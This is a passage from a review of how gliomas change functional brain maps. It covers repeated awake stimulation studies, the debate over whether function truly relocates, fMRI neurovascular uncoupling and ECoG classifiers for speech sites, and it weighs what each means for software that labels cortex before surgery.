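Only the 13 sites in the first two rows (25%) must have changed between the operations. The 19 sites in the third row include both sites that stopped responding and sites that had never responded, and Gibb and colleagues do not give separate numbers. The share of sites that observably changed is therefore between 25% and 63%. The researchers classed only one patient as having new positive sites in the exposed cortex, so most or all of the nine gains probably came from that patient.

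The rule is easier to defend in the motor fold, where surgeons expect nearly every spot to do something, than in language cortex. Applied to all 117 sites in the UCSF series, it could raise the number of "plastic" sites from 10 to 104, because 94 of the 117 were negative both times. Gibb and colleagues call their definition conservative, since any motor or sensory deficit ruled out plasticity of that kind. That strictness could have hidden some real changes, but it does not justify counting a site that never responded as one that moved. The study does show that the response to stimulation can change within months, even in the primary motor and sensory cortex.

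### Wider language areas and shifts between hemispheres

Few patients have two awake operations, so many researchers compare different patients, each at a single point in time. Nakajima, Osada and colleagues studied 62 patients with left-hemisphere gliomas in *More widespread functionality of posterior language area in patients with brain tumors* (2024). The tumour extended into Wernicke's area in 20 patients but not in the other 42. All of them named pictures during stimulation.

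The difference appeared in the back part of the supramarginal gyrus, a fold of the parietal lobe just above Wernicke's area. Among patients stimulated there, 47% of those with a tumour in Wernicke's area had a positive response, compared with none of the others. (The abstract gives 8% for the second group, but the detailed results give 0%.) The difference remained when the researchers excluded patients whose tumour reached the supramarginal gyrus. This pattern is consistent with recruitment of nearby cortex.

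The study cannot show that language moved in any of these patients, because nobody mapped their language areas before the tumour appeared. Surgeons also open the skull where the tumour is, so they stimulated Wernicke's area or its surroundings in only 20 of the 42 comparison patients and found 13 positive points. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for repeated measurements in the same people.

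They also looked at why language would spread to that fold in particular. From resting-state fMRI in 40 of the patients, they calculated each area's betweenness centrality, the share of the shortest routes between other areas that pass through it. The back of the supramarginal gyrus scored high, which makes it a hub of the network. But it also scored high in patients with tumours on the right and in healthy people, so the tumour did not turn it into a hub. Language may have spread there because the area was already well connected.

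Researchers who study shifts between hemispheres often rely on a similar comparison. Napolitano, Spitoni and colleagues (2026), in *Resting-State Coactivation Patterns of Language Reorganization in Brain Tumors*, examined 106 right-handed patients with tumours on the left. They calculated a laterality index for language from task fMRI and classed dominance as atypical if the index was below 0.2, as it was in 40 of the 102 patients with a result (39%). Imaging studies of healthy right-handers found right-sided language in far fewer people, at most 7.5%, although the atypical group also includes patients who use both hemispheres for language.

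The number of patients with atypical language dominance depended heavily on the region measured. It was 32 based on Broca's area alone and 57 based on Wernicke's area. Napolitano and colleagues used atypical dominance as a proxy for reorganisation, so the same patient could count as reorganised in one region but not the other. A single scan also cannot distinguish patients whose language moved from those who always had it on both sides, or from those in whom the tumour weakened the fMRI signal on the left.

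Repeated scans avoid part of this problem. *Central nervous system regulation of diffuse glioma growth and invasion* describes a study that compared patients at diagnosis and at first recurrence using magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head. The balance of language between the hemispheres shifted in about 30% of the patients. They had surgery between the scans, so the tumour may not have been the only cause.

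Cirillo and colleagues review another study, in which researchers repeated task fMRI about five months after patients had low-grade gliomas removed. The largest changes were near the cavity in the left hemisphere, and their pattern did not differ between patients who had recovered from language problems and those who had not. Changes on a functional map are therefore not always signs of recovery.

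Bonaudo, Schapira and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Invasive Measurement of Cortical Plasticity in Brain Tumour Surgery*, reached a similar conclusion with navigated TMS. They enrolled 69 patients in Florence and could compare maps from before and after surgery in 54. Software deformed the earlier map to match the later one and calculated the displacement in millimetres. In patients with high-grade gliomas in the left hemisphere, a larger displacement was associated with a worse change in scores on a short cognitive test (correlation −0.80). The researchers concluded that extensive reorganisation may reflect more disruption of the network rather than better compensation.

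The measured shifts seem too large to be real movements of function. Language maps shifted by an average of about 50 mm, nearly a third of the length of the brain, within roughly three months of surgery. Motor maps shifted by 29 mm, although a single navigated TMS motor map usually lies within a few millimetres of the DES result. The index probably includes a good deal of scatter in where the examiners placed the coil and which pulses caused errors.

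### Tissue that rarely changes

Motor cortex changes less than language cortex. In Picart and colleagues' series, 85% of motor sites stayed positive, against 42% of language sites. *Motor Functional Reorganization Is Triggered by Tumor Infiltration* mapped 73 motor points in 27 operations and found 60 of them where anatomy predicted. The other 13, from six cases, had moved either to a different fold or within the motor fold.

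Studies that repeated navigated TMS also had mixed results. One study reviewed by Cirillo and colleagues found no significant shift in motor maps across 20 patients as a group, although three individual patients' maps did change. In another, the maps shifted mainly forwards or backwards rather than sideways, and the shifts were larger when more time had passed between the two maps.

The motor cortex can probably reorganise less because it is the brain's main outlet to the spinal cord. Other areas of cortex can help plan a movement, but the command still has to reach the muscles. Ng, Duffau and Herbet describe a gradient, from little change in the primary motor and sensory areas to much more in areas that combine many kinds of information, such as the prefrontal cortex.

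White-matter tracts seem to reorganise least. *Mapping neuroplastic potential in brain-damaged patients* (Herbet et al., 2016) combined MRI scans with stimulation results from 231 patients who had surgery for low-grade gliomas. In the resulting atlas, plasticity was high in most of the cortex but low in primary areas, a few hubs and the tracts, especially tracts that link areas within a hemisphere or run to and from the cortex.

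The atlas is indirect evidence, because it does not compare two maps of the same patient. If a patient is well after a surgeon removes a piece of cortex, another area may have taken over its function, or the piece may never have had an essential function. The atlas is therefore a better guide to what patients can do without than to which functions have moved. Ng, Duffau and Herbet cite it to show how little of certain tracts surgeons can remove, and that conclusion holds under either explanation.

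Picart and colleagues conclude from repeated operations that tumour invasion of the white-matter tracts is the main limit on reorganisation. This makes sense if a newly recruited area still needs the existing tracts to reach the rest of its network. In their high-plasticity group, 83% of the tumours had mostly sharp borders, while 84% of those in the low-plasticity group had indistinct borders. Tumour left behind after surgery lay purely below the cortex in 68% of the low-plasticity group. At the second operation, surgeons removed an average of 92% of the tumour in the high-plasticity group and 88% in the low-plasticity group.

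Some researchers think the tracts can change. *Involvement of White Matter Language Tracts in Glioma* cites patients whose right arcuate fasciculus gained fibres after surgeons removed an arteriovenous malformation, while their language improved. In patients with left-sided gliomas, a shift in tract strength towards the right was associated with more language activity on that side. These changes occurred on the undamaged side, so they do not suggest that a patient could recover if the left arcuate fasciculus were cut. Kong, Gibb and Tate (2016), in *Neuroplasticity*, describe damage to tracts as probably irreversible.

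A tool that marks tracts may therefore stay accurate longer than one that marks language cortex, provided it accounts for tissue the tumour or surgery has pushed aside. *Two-step awake craniotomy for diffuse supratentorial gliomas* reports 12 planned second operations, and in every one, stimulation still found functional tracts deep in the cavity.

### Do slow tumours change the map more?

Slow-growing tumours are usually thought to cause more reorganisation than fast-growing ones, because the brain has more time to adapt. In the 2020 review, Duffau uses this to explain why people with low-grade gliomas in supposedly essential areas often have few or no symptoms. The contrast between the six metastases and the three slow lesions also supports this view.

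Other results do not clearly fit the idea that functional maps change more around slow-growing tumours. Gibb and colleagues found that functional sites had changed in glioblastoma after only seven months, and small untreated glioblastomas can double in size in 50 days. In Nakajima and colleagues' study, half of the patients with a tumour in Wernicke's area had grade 4 gliomas, the fastest-growing grade, yet the group as a whole had the wider language area. Napolitano and colleagues found no significant difference in their measures of brain activity between low-grade gliomas, high-grade gliomas and metastases.

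Bonaudo and colleagues found that language maps moved further in high-grade than in low-grade gliomas (57 against 31 mm), as did maps for mental arithmetic (66 against 48 mm). Across the whole brain, movement maps moved less in high-grade gliomas (29 against 37 mm). None of these differences was statistically significant, although in their abstract, the researchers report greater displacement in high-grade tumours, "particularly in motor and language networks".

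Some of the disagreement probably comes from confusing how much a map changes with how well the patient copes. A fast-growing tumour could disrupt the map severely and leave the patient impaired, while a slow-growing one could produce smaller changes that preserve speech. The evidence that patients cope better with slow tumours is stronger than the evidence that slow tumours change the map more. To settle which kind changes the map more, researchers would have to stimulate patients with each kind twice, at similar intervals and with the same definition of a changed site. The published series differ on all of these.

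For now, tumour grade is a poor guide to whether a label is still valid. A surgeon should not assume that a glioblastoma patient's map has stayed the same just because the tumour grows fast, or that a low-grade patient's speech area has moved away from the tumour just because it grows slowly.

### An old label at a new operation

If surgeons in the UCSF series had relied on each patient's first stimulation map when operating on a recurrent tumour, they would have been warned about 13 of the 14 sites that were positive at the second operation. They would also have had nine false warnings, so the main error would have been leaving removable tissue in place. These figures are an optimistic estimate for any tool that reproduces first-operation labels, because the first map was the best available at the time.

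The same approach would have been dangerous in Picart and colleagues' series. Of the 167 language and motor sites that were positive at the second operation, 71 (43%) had not been positive at the first, so the old map would have missed them. A surgeon cannot tell in advance which series a new patient will resemble.

The UCSF results can also be written as probabilities:

P(positive now | positive before) = 13/22, or about 59%

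P(positive now | negative before) = 1/95, or about 1%.

Even after four years, the chance that a former speech site is still functional is far above 10%, the cutoff that applies when losing a functional site counts as nine times worse than sparing a harmless one. Plasticity is therefore a reason to test the site again, but it doesn't justify assuming the site is safe to remove. The 71 gains in the other series make it unwise to rely on the 1% figure for old negative sites.

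A model trained only on first operations has no examples of these changes. If a site's function changes but its measurements look the same, which is concept shift within a single patient, the model will keep giving the site its old label. The labelling tools described earlier do not take a previous stimulation map or its age as input.

Researchers could train a model on repeated operations, but the data are scarce. Only 18 of the 561 patients in the UCSF records and 6 of the 207 glioblastoma patients whom Gibb and colleagues considered had usable second maps, about 3% each. These patients had also lived long enough and stayed well enough to have another awake operation, so they may have adapted better than most. Ng and colleagues' series of 101 patients is a more promising start. Such a model might also use the sharpness of the tumour's border, which separated patients with many changed sites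 from those with few.

A low-grade glioma may have been changing the map for years before a surgeon first stimulates the brain, so even data from first operations can reflect reorganisation. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier stimulation maps, which came largely from tumour patients, show such a wide language area around the supramarginal gyrus. A model trained on those patients learns a mixture of original and relocated sites, all labelled the same way. It may then mark the supramarginal gyrus as a language area in a patient whose language never spread there, and mark a site elsewhere as safe to remove when it has only recently become essential.

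## Whether function has moved or only the measurement has changed

When a functional map changes, a piece of cortex may have taken on a new function, but it may also have been performing part of that function all along, or the surgeon may have tested it differently the second time. Two stimulation maps are rarely enough to tell these explanations apart.

Makin and Krakauer (*Against cortical reorganisation*, 2023) argue that intact cortex does not take on new functions after an injury, even in early childhood. They re-examined ten well-known lines of evidence on topics such as blindness, amputation and stroke, but not brain tumours. They accept that patients recover, sometimes dramatically, and that connections between neurons strengthen and weaken. In their view, recovery draws on abilities the surviving tissue already had, and some of the apparent change comes from how researchers draw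 brain maps.

### What would count as a new function

Makin and Krakauer set three conditions for true reorganisation. A brain area must receive a new kind of input or, in the motor cortex, produce a new kind of output. It must perform a computation it does not perform in a typical brain. The rest of the brain must use the result to guide behaviour.

An experiment on newborn ferrets comes close to showing that function can move. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed patches that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. When the researchers destroyed this cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect light through the rewired pathway. Makin and Krakauer object that the ferrets only had to detect light, so the test did not show that they could use the new response to angles.

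Few findings from surgery could meet this standard, because DES shows whether a patient needs a patch of cortex but little about what the patch computes. Makin and Krakauer do, however, give stimulation more weight than recordings of activity. If stimulating a site moves a finger, the site can evidently drive that finger, so a change in a stimulation map could in principle meet their third condition.

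However, they doubt that such changes explain recovery. In one study, researchers caused small strokes in the hand area of monkeys' motor cortex and then trained the animals to use the hand. The monkeys regained their dexterity within three to four weeks. Stimulating some sites next to the stroke now moved the fingers and wrist, where it had formerly moved the elbow and shoulder. But in an earlier study, monkeys regained their dexterity without training in about two months while the finger area near the stroke shrank, so recovery did not require the finger area to expand.

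In another experiment, two monkeys recovered after losing the whole hand area. Disabling the rest of the primary motor cortex did not bring the weakness back, but damaging the premotor cortex did. Makin and Krakauer count this as existing capacity, because the premotor cortex already had hand areas before the injury. The monkeys now depended on the premotor cortex, which matters more to a surgeon than whether its role was new.

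### Maps that record only the strongest function

Many brain maps colour each spot by whatever activates it most. Makin and Krakauer describe an fMRI study that shows how this can make function seem to move when it hasn't. Researchers mapped the fingers in the sensory cortex, numbed the index finger with a nerve block, and made a new map using only the other four fingers. The neighbouring fingers seemed to have taken over the index finger's territory. The researchers then remade the map from the scans taken before the block, again leaving out the index finger, and got statistically the same result. The territory had responded to the neighbouring fingers from the start, but the original map showed only the strongest response.

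A DES map has a similar weakness, because it records only whether stimulation causes enough errors to count. Suppose sites A and B both contribute to naming, and naming fails when stimulation leaves less than 50 units of capacity. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Operation | A contributes | B contributes | Left when stimulating A | Left when stimulating B | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
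| First | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | A positive, B negative |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | A negative, B positive |

Sites A and B both contributed to naming at both operations. Only the balance between them changed, but the map shows naming as having moved from A to B.

This could explain some of the changes that surgeons have seen. In Gibb and colleagues' study, four sites in the motor and sensory cortex switched from one function to another. The areas for neighbouring body parts overlap, so a small change in balance could decide which part responds. The new motor sites that Duffau found within half an hour also fit this explanation. *Central nervous system regulation of diffuse glioma growth and invasion* attributes the preserved function in the UCSF results to either remodelled circuits or the activation of latent ones.

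### The debate since 2023

The argument also applies to language that seems to switch hemispheres. Makin and Krakauer point out that language tasks also activate the right hemisphere in healthy people, though less strongly. In a person born without a left temporal lobe, language activated the same right-sided areas. *Recovery of Verbal Working Memory Depends on Left Hemisphere White Matter Tracts* (2025) takes a similar view of recovery after brain damage and describes an emerging consensus that language does not move to the right hemisphere on a large scale.

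Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain everything seen in people born blind. Their "visual" cortex responds more strongly as sentences become grammatically more complex, and those with greater activation do better on grammar tasks. Makin and Krakauer consider many such experiments confounded. Xiao and colleagues still use "reorganisation" to describe what changes, without assuming that the cortex has acquired new computations. Their evidence is a limited guide to glioma patients, because several of these effects are weaker in people who lose their sight as adults.

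Maps can also change without any area gaining a new function. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* (2026) found that people who had injured a hand nerve had less typical finger maps in the sensory cortex on both sides of the brain, including the map of the uninjured hand. The researchers suggest that inhibition in the cortex had fallen, or that the patients had started to use both hands differently. They could not check the second idea because they had not measured everyday hand use.

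### Why two stimulation maps can differ

A stimulation map can change even if the brain has not. If a site responds only at 4 mA and an after-discharge forces the surgeon down to 3 mA at the second operation, the site will appear to have lost its function. The same happens if a site is needed for reading but the second team tests only naming. Sedation can make a site appear to have gained a function, because a drowsy patient makes mistakes that the current did not cause.

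Surgeons can compare only the places they exposed and tested both times. They also have to match those places, often from photographs. On a 1 cm grid like Gibb and colleagues', if one photograph is shifted 5 mm along one axis of the grid, half of each square covers tissue that was in the next square before. Removing a tumour also changes the shape of the surrounding cortex, so a perfect match may not exist.

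Even with identical methods, some borderline sites will test positive one time and negative the next. Suppose a site has the same chance, p, of testing positive at each of two operations. The chance of a loss (positive, then negative) is p(1 − p), and a gain (negative, then positive) is equally likely. Random error should therefore produce about as many losses as gains, whatever mix of sites the surgeon tests.

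Southwell and colleagues found nine losses and one gain. If each of these ten changes was equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

Here, 1 is the number of ways to get ten losses, and 10 is the number of ways to get nine losses and one gain. Southwell and colleagues reported the counts but did not do this calculation. The calculation suggests that random error alone is an unlikely explanation.

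The calculation overstates this evidence because it treats the ten changes as independent. Only six patients had lost a motor or language site, and one misaligned photograph or drowsy patient could change the results at several sites. If the gain was in a seventh patient, counting patients instead of sites gives six patients with losses and one with a gain, and the probability rises to about 0.13.

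The choice of sites could also bias the result towards losses. About 19% of the retested sites had been positive at the first operation, compared with about 6% of the sites in the hospital's 2008 language series. Movement sites may explain some of this difference. But if surgeons were more likely to retest sites that had been positive, they would have included more false positives from the first operation, which would later look like losses. A slightly lower current at the second operation would also produce mostly losses. A small probability doesn't rule out any of these systematic differences.

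The larger series in *Iterative Surgical Resections of Diffuse Glioma With Awake Mapping* had a different result. Picart and colleagues found 77 losses and 71 gains for language and motor function combined. Counting losses and gains cannot distinguish real relocation from random error, because both would produce a nearly even split. A function that moves from one tested site to another causes one loss and one gain.

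Losses and gains were roughly even overall, but language sites had more losses than gains (69 versus 47), while movement sites had more gains than losses (24 versus 8). The same calculation gives probabilities of about 0.05 for language and 0.007 for movement, although it again ignores the grouping of sites within patients. Using a lower current in all the second operations could not explain both trends, because it would have reduced the number of movement sites too.

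Recovery times make it less likely that the changes in the maps were only measurement error, because error alone would be unlikely to coincide with faster recovery. In Picart and colleagues' high-plasticity group, patients regained independence in an average of 38 hours after the second operation, compared with 78 hours after the first. The low-plasticity group showed no significant improvement.

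Ng and colleagues found more changes in some regions than in others, which could happen by chance if stimulation gives less consistent results in the regions with more changes. Speech sites also tended to shift upwards and backwards. Chance explains this less well, because random errors have no preferred direction, but a consistent error in aligning the two maps could still produce such a shift.

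### Removing a site that used to be positive

Removing tissue is a stricter test of whether function has moved than stimulating it. The best evidence against the sceptics' view is therefore the case in *Beyond Broca’s and Wernicke’s* of a patient whose surgeons removed Wernicke's area once it no longer tested positive.

*Complete recovery after surgical resection of left Wernicke's area in awake patient* (Sarubbo, 2012) describes a right-handed woman of 38 with a low-grade glioma. After rehabilitation that focused on verbal working memory, she returned to her normal social and working life within two months. Her language examination was normal.

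During the operation, stimulation still disrupted her speech at the left insula and at two tracts around Wernicke's area, so the current and the tasks could find language sites. She also kept her language after the surgeons removed the tissue where stimulation had no effect, so the negative result there was almost certainly correct.

The earlier positive result is less certain. The surgeons left the tissue in place at the first operation, so nobody can confirm that she needed it then. Some patients seem never to have needed this area. In another patient described in the same review, surgeons found no language sites in the left superior temporal, middle temporal or supramarginal gyri, and they removed the glioma there without causing a language deficit. Surgeons are also more likely to publish a striking recovery than a failure, so one case does not show how often such an operation would succeed.

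If both maps were right, the woman's brain stopped depending on tissue it had once needed. This does not show that another area took on a new function. Makin and Krakauer would expect her later language activity in both hemispheres to come from areas that had always contributed a little to language.

The earlier positive result makes this case valuable. *Functional Translocation of Broca's Area in a Low-Grade Left Frontal Glioma* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a right-handed patient in whom stimulation of Broca's area caused no speech errors at either of two operations about three months apart. At the first, the surgeons raised the current to 8 mA, twice the UCSF maximum, but still left the tumour beneath Broca's area for fear of harming speech. At the second, they removed the expected location of Broca's area, and the patient's speech remained normal.

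Li and colleagues conclude that speech production had moved, probably to the right hemisphere, where fMRI showed activity. But nobody had ever found a positive site in this patient's Broca's area. The patient may always have relied on the right hemisphere, as a few right-handed people do, or on nearby cortex on the left. The case shows that the surgeons could safely remove the tissue, but it doesn't show that speech production had moved from there.

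### What this means for a label

If Makin and Krakauer are right, a yes-or-no label is incomplete even when the surgeon first makes it. In the invented example, site B was negative at the first operation but supplied 30% of the capacity for naming. A model trained on that result would learn to label B as safe to remove. The patient might speak normally without B, but would have less in reserve if the tumour later damaged A. A better label would estimate how much each site contributes and which other sites could replace it. Surgeons' usual records of positive and negative sites do not contain this information.

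If functions do move to new places, a label can be complete when it is made, but it must be dated, and the surgeon needs a new measurement before relying on it. Neither view supports a fixed label. A surgeon deciding whether to remove a site needs to know whether the patient depends on it now, however that dependence arose.

The two views differ more in what software could predict. Latent capacity might show up in recordings before a site becomes essential, so a model could learn which negative sites are likely to turn positive. Nakajima and colleagues found that the back of the supramarginal gyrus is already a well-connected hub in healthy people, which hints that this may be possible. If an area can acquire a wholly new role, earlier recordings may contain no sign of it.

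Researchers could test this by recording ECoG at a first operation and later examining those recordings at the sites that have become positive by the second. If the recordings from those sites already carried information about the words the patient was saying, at least some of the capacity was there before the map changed.

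## How a tumour distorts the signals that the tools read

A recording can reveal function, including latent capacity, only if the signal reflects that function in the same way near a tumour as elsewhere. Gliomas change both the blood vessels that fMRI depends on and the electrical activity that ECoG records. A tool can therefore mislabel cortex even where function has not moved.

### From nerve activity to an fMRI signal

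fMRI does not detect neurons firing, only a change in the blood a few seconds later. Agarwal, Welker and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Neurovascular Uncoupling in Brain Gliomas*, set out the steps in between. Active neurons take oxygen from nearby capillaries. The neurotransmitters they release also act on astrocytes, support cells that touch both neurons and blood vessels. The astrocytes then release substances that widen the small arteries, and more blood flows in. The surplus of oxygen lowers the share of haemoglobin without oxygen in the small veins downstream. Such haemoglobin weakens the MRI signal, so the signal rises.

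A tumour can break this chain between the neurons and the arteries. High-grade gliomas grow abnormal new vessels, which is probably the main cause of neurovascular uncoupling around them. Around low-grade gliomas, the cause may be that astrocytes lose contact with the vessels, so the signal to widen doesn't reach them. Arteries near a tumour may also be fully widened already to keep the tissue supplied. Neurons can then fire normally without a further rise in blood flow, so the scan shows no activity there.

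Agarwal and colleagues describe a 58-year-old man with a glioblastoma around the left central sulcus. He could move his right hand and his tongue well enough to do the tasks in the scanner. Task fMRI showed normal activity in the right motor cortex but none in the left, and the surgeons had to find the left motor cortex by stimulation. A tool that relied on this scan would have labelled his working hand area as safe to remove.

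Resting-state fMRI has the same weakness because it measures the same blood-oxygen signal. Agarwal's group studied patients with low-grade gliomas near the central sulcus. The patients could tap the fingers of both hands, but the resting signal in their sensorimotor cortex was weaker on the tumour side. The group found the same in two patients scanned at 7 tesla, more than twice the usual field strength. A stronger magnet measures the blood response more precisely but cannot restore a response that the vessels do not produce.

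fMRI is therefore least reliable where the surgeon most needs it. For language areas less than 1 cm from the tumour, and for high-grade or vessel-rich tumours, Leone and colleagues report a sensitivity of 37.1% and a specificity of 83.4%. In the series of Wernicke's area described earlier, fMRI had the opposite fault and showed activity at most of the negative sites too. Thresholds and tasks probably explain part of this contrast, but a surgeon cannot assume that fMRI always errs on the side of caution.

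### Testing the vessels

Clinicians can check for uncoupling by asking the patient to hold their breath in the scanner. In the version used at Johns Hopkins, the patient completes four cycles of breathing normally for 40 seconds, breathing in for 4 and holding for 16. Holding the breath raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens healthy vessels throughout the brain, and the patient does not have to speak or move. Where the signal does not rise as expected, the vessels cannot respond properly, so a blank patch on the task map is little evidence of whether the neurons there are active.

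In the 58-year-old man, the breath-hold test showed a poor response across most of the left frontal lobe, including the motor cortex where fMRI had shown no activity. A poor response means that fMRI may have missed activity, but it cannot show which of the affected tissue is working. Some patients also struggle to hold their breath long enough, and repeat tests may give inconsistent results unless someone measures the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out.

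Uncoupling is easier to check for in movement areas. Each hemisphere has its own hand area, so if both hands work but only one area shows activity, uncoupling is the likely reason. Language doesn't allow this comparison, so weak activity on the left could mean either uncoupling or that the patient's language is on the right.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to recover the missing motor signal. They measured how strongly each voxel's signal fluctuated at rest, then scaled up the task signal on the tumour side by this ratio:

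correction = average fluctuation on the healthy side / fluctuation in the voxel.

The method would double the task signal of a voxel that fluctuated half as much as the healthy side. The corrected signals rose and fell in time with the task, as they did in the other hemisphere, which suggests that the method recovered real activity. But it assumes that weak fluctuations come from faulty vessels. If the tumour has silenced the neurons, there is no activity to recover. The healthy side may also be an unreliable standard, because gliomas may alter vessels there too.

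### When language seems to move to the right

*Pseudo-Reorganization of Language Cortical Function at fMR Imaging* (Ulmer, Krouwer and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known example of this error. A 19-year-old left-handed man suddenly lost his speech for about a minute, and then his right arm moved uncontrollably for another 20 seconds. MRI showed a large tumour in his left frontal lobe, which turned out to be a grade II astrocytoma, a slow-growing glioma. When he thought of words in the scanner, the scans showed strong activity in the right lower frontal lobe and hardly any in the left. Because he was left-handed, it was believable that his language areas were on the right.

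Stimulation contradicted the scan, as current at the upper edge of the tumour, on the left, stopped his speech. The surgeons left that area in place and removed only part of the tumour, and he had no language deficit afterwards. If they had trusted the scan, they might have cut through the speech area.

The scan also slightly misplaced the left-sided speech area, showing a small patch of activity just in front of the site where stimulation stopped speech. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that uncoupling had suppressed the signal from part of the area, leaving only its front edge visible. fMRI and stimulation gave exactly the same location for the hand area, which was further from the tumour.

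*Lesion-induced pseudo-dominance at functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Ulmer, Hacein-Bey and colleagues, 2004) then looked for the same pattern in 50 patients, 31 of whom had gliomas. The patients had 85 functional areas within 5 mm of a lesion. In 23 of these (27%), the signal was weak near the lesion and normal or stronger in the matching area on the other side, as if the function had switched hemispheres. Stimulation, Wada tests or the patients' deficits contradicted the scan in seven patients, four of whom had gliomas. The researchers classed a real shift as proven in one patient, probable in two and possible in 13.

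The researchers disproved more of the apparent shifts than they proved, but they could not settle 13 cases, so we cannot conclude that most apparent shifts are false.

A laterality index cannot distinguish between the two explanations, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The example applies the same formula as before to the amount of active cortex on each side of the scan.

| Situation | Left | Right | Index |
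|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tumour | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Language partly shifts to the right | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Uncoupling hides much of the left side | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Uncoupling hides nearly all of the left side | 10 | 20 | −0.33 |

The second and third patients have the same index, although language has moved only in the second. The fourth appears to have language on the right, although it has not moved. The separate left and right totals would help if clinicians could compare them with totals from before the tumour, but patients rarely have a language scan while they are healthy.

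Group comparisons have the same problem. Physician's Weekly summarises a study in which the average index for Broca's area was 0.28 in patients with tumours towards the front of the left hemisphere and 0.70 in those with similar tumours on the right. The researchers warned surgeons not to treat a low index as a sign that it is safe to remove a tumour near Broca's area.

*Effect of tumor genetics, pathology, and location on fMRI of language reorganization* interprets a similar pattern as real reorganisation. Patients with left-sided tumours had more activity on the right than healthy people usually do, while patients with right-sided tumours mostly had language on the left. Uncoupling caused by a left-sided tumour would produce the same result, because it weakens the signal from the side that normally dominates. The paper's stronger argument is that other researchers have found language shifts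 with magnetoencephalography (MEG) and magnetic stimulation, neither of which relies on blood flow.

Right-sided activity can also correctly indicate that a patient needs the right hemisphere for language. In *Separating the forest from the palm trees*, three patients had unusually strong activity in the right frontal lobe. Stimulation during awake surgery confirmed that they needed the right hemisphere for language, so a surgeon who dismissed the activity as an artefact could have harmed them. The result does not show whether language had moved there or had always been there.

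A scan with these features therefore calls for a different kind of test. *Determining hemispheric language dominance from MEG beta-power modulations* notes that uncoupling may explain some disagreements between fMRI and MEG. MEG can reveal activity that fMRI misses, but it cannot show which active areas the patient could do without, so it cannot identify tissue that is safe to remove. Stimulation can do both, though only where the skull is open. A positive site on the left proves that the left hemisphere is still involved in language, but a few negative sites there do not prove that language has moved to the right.

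### Electrical activity in infiltrated cortex

ECoG measures electrical activity rather than blood flow, so neurovascular uncoupling does not affect it. But gliomas also change how neurons fire. In *Glioblastoma remodelling of human neural circuits decreases survival*, researchers recorded from the left hemisphere of awake patients as they named 48 drawings of objects and animals. Earlier scans had shown that all the patients processed language on the left. Staff kept the room quiet during the test.

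*Electrophysiology of gliomas* (Minns, Useinovic and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and related work. When patients named things, high-gamma activity in normal-looking cortex rose in confined areas known to plan and start speech. It also rose in cortex infiltrated by tumour, so that tissue was still responding to the task, but the rise was more diffuse and included areas outside the usual language regions.

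The activity in infiltrated cortex also carried less information about the task. In normal-looking cortex, high-gamma activity increased more when patients said longer words. The researchers could not detect this difference in infiltrated cortex, and software could not distinguish words of one syllable from longer words using recordings of infiltrated cortex. Motor cortex can lose detail in a similar way. In patients without a glioma there, each finger had its own location, but in patients with one, the finger areas were spread out and not separate.

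Gliomas probably distort these signals partly by making nearby neurons too excitable. Glioma cells release glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, and the signals that normally restrain neurons weaken or start to excite them. In brain recordings, electrical power normally falls as frequency rises, but in one study it fell less steeply at high frequencies in cortex infiltrated by tumour, which the researchers took as a sign of excess excitation. The slope was flattest in IDH-wildtype glioblastomas. Studies of lower frequencies have found different patterns, so the slope is not yet a dependable marker.

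These changes could cause two opposite errors in a classifier. One that treats strong high-gamma activity as a sign of function may flag a wide area, including tissue the patient could do without. A classifier that selects electrodes that stand out from their neighbours may miss an essential site because the neighbours are active too. The speech-arrest model of Emami and colleagues was trained on data from epilepsy patients, so its good score doesn't show that it would avoid either error in a patient with a glioma.

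### Finding speech sites in a resting recording

The most direct test of whether ECoG can find speech sites in gliomas is a July 2025 preprint by Ambati, Persad and colleagues at UCSF and its partners, *Electrocorticographic Detection of Speech Networks in Glioma-infiltrated Cortex*. They compared positive and negative language sites from several centres with recordings from electrodes at the same places. In IDH-mutant gliomas, positive sites were more active during speech, and their signals carried more information about language and meaning. Classifiers could also distinguish positive from negative sites using recordings made at rest, which would be especially useful for patients who cannot speak well enough for awake mapping.

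None of these differences appeared in IDH-wildtype glioblastomas. The patients had positive sites, but neither the speech recordings nor the resting recordings distinguished these sites from negative ones, possibly because excess excitation raises activity at both and hides the difference.

The preprint's abstract gives no sample sizes or classifier scores, but an earlier poster from UCSF and the University of Michigan gives both. *Prediction of Critical Speech Sites in Glioma-Infiltrated Cortex* (Ambati, Herr and colleagues, 2025) covered 91 patients, 48 with glioblastomas and 43 with oligodendrogliomas or astrocytomas, which the researchers grouped as low-grade. Surgeons had stimulated 1,421 sites, but only 512 matched an electrode, and 49 of those were positive. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each tumour group on the strength of the resting signal at different frequencies,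 using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

In low-grade gliomas, positive sites had stronger signals in all four frequency bands between 8 and 150 cycles per second. In glioblastomas, positive sites differed only in the highest band, from 70 to 150. The classifiers were 94% accurate for low-grade gliomas and 92% accurate for glioblastomas, so this poster reports success in the tumour type where the preprint found no distinguishing signal.

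The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems. Across all 512 sites, a program that called every site negative would be right 90.4% of the time without using any recordings. The poster does not give the number of sites for each tumour type, but if every patient contributed about the same number, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Tumour type | Estimated sites | Positive sites | Accuracy if all called negative | Classifier's accuracy |
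|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade glioma | 242 | 29 | 88% | 94% |
| Glioblastoma | 270 | 20 | 93% | 92% |

On this estimate, the low-grade classifier had learned something useful, but the glioblastoma classifier did no better than a program that never gives a warning. The glioblastoma test set would have contained only about four positive sites, so the classifier could have missed them all and still scored about 92%.

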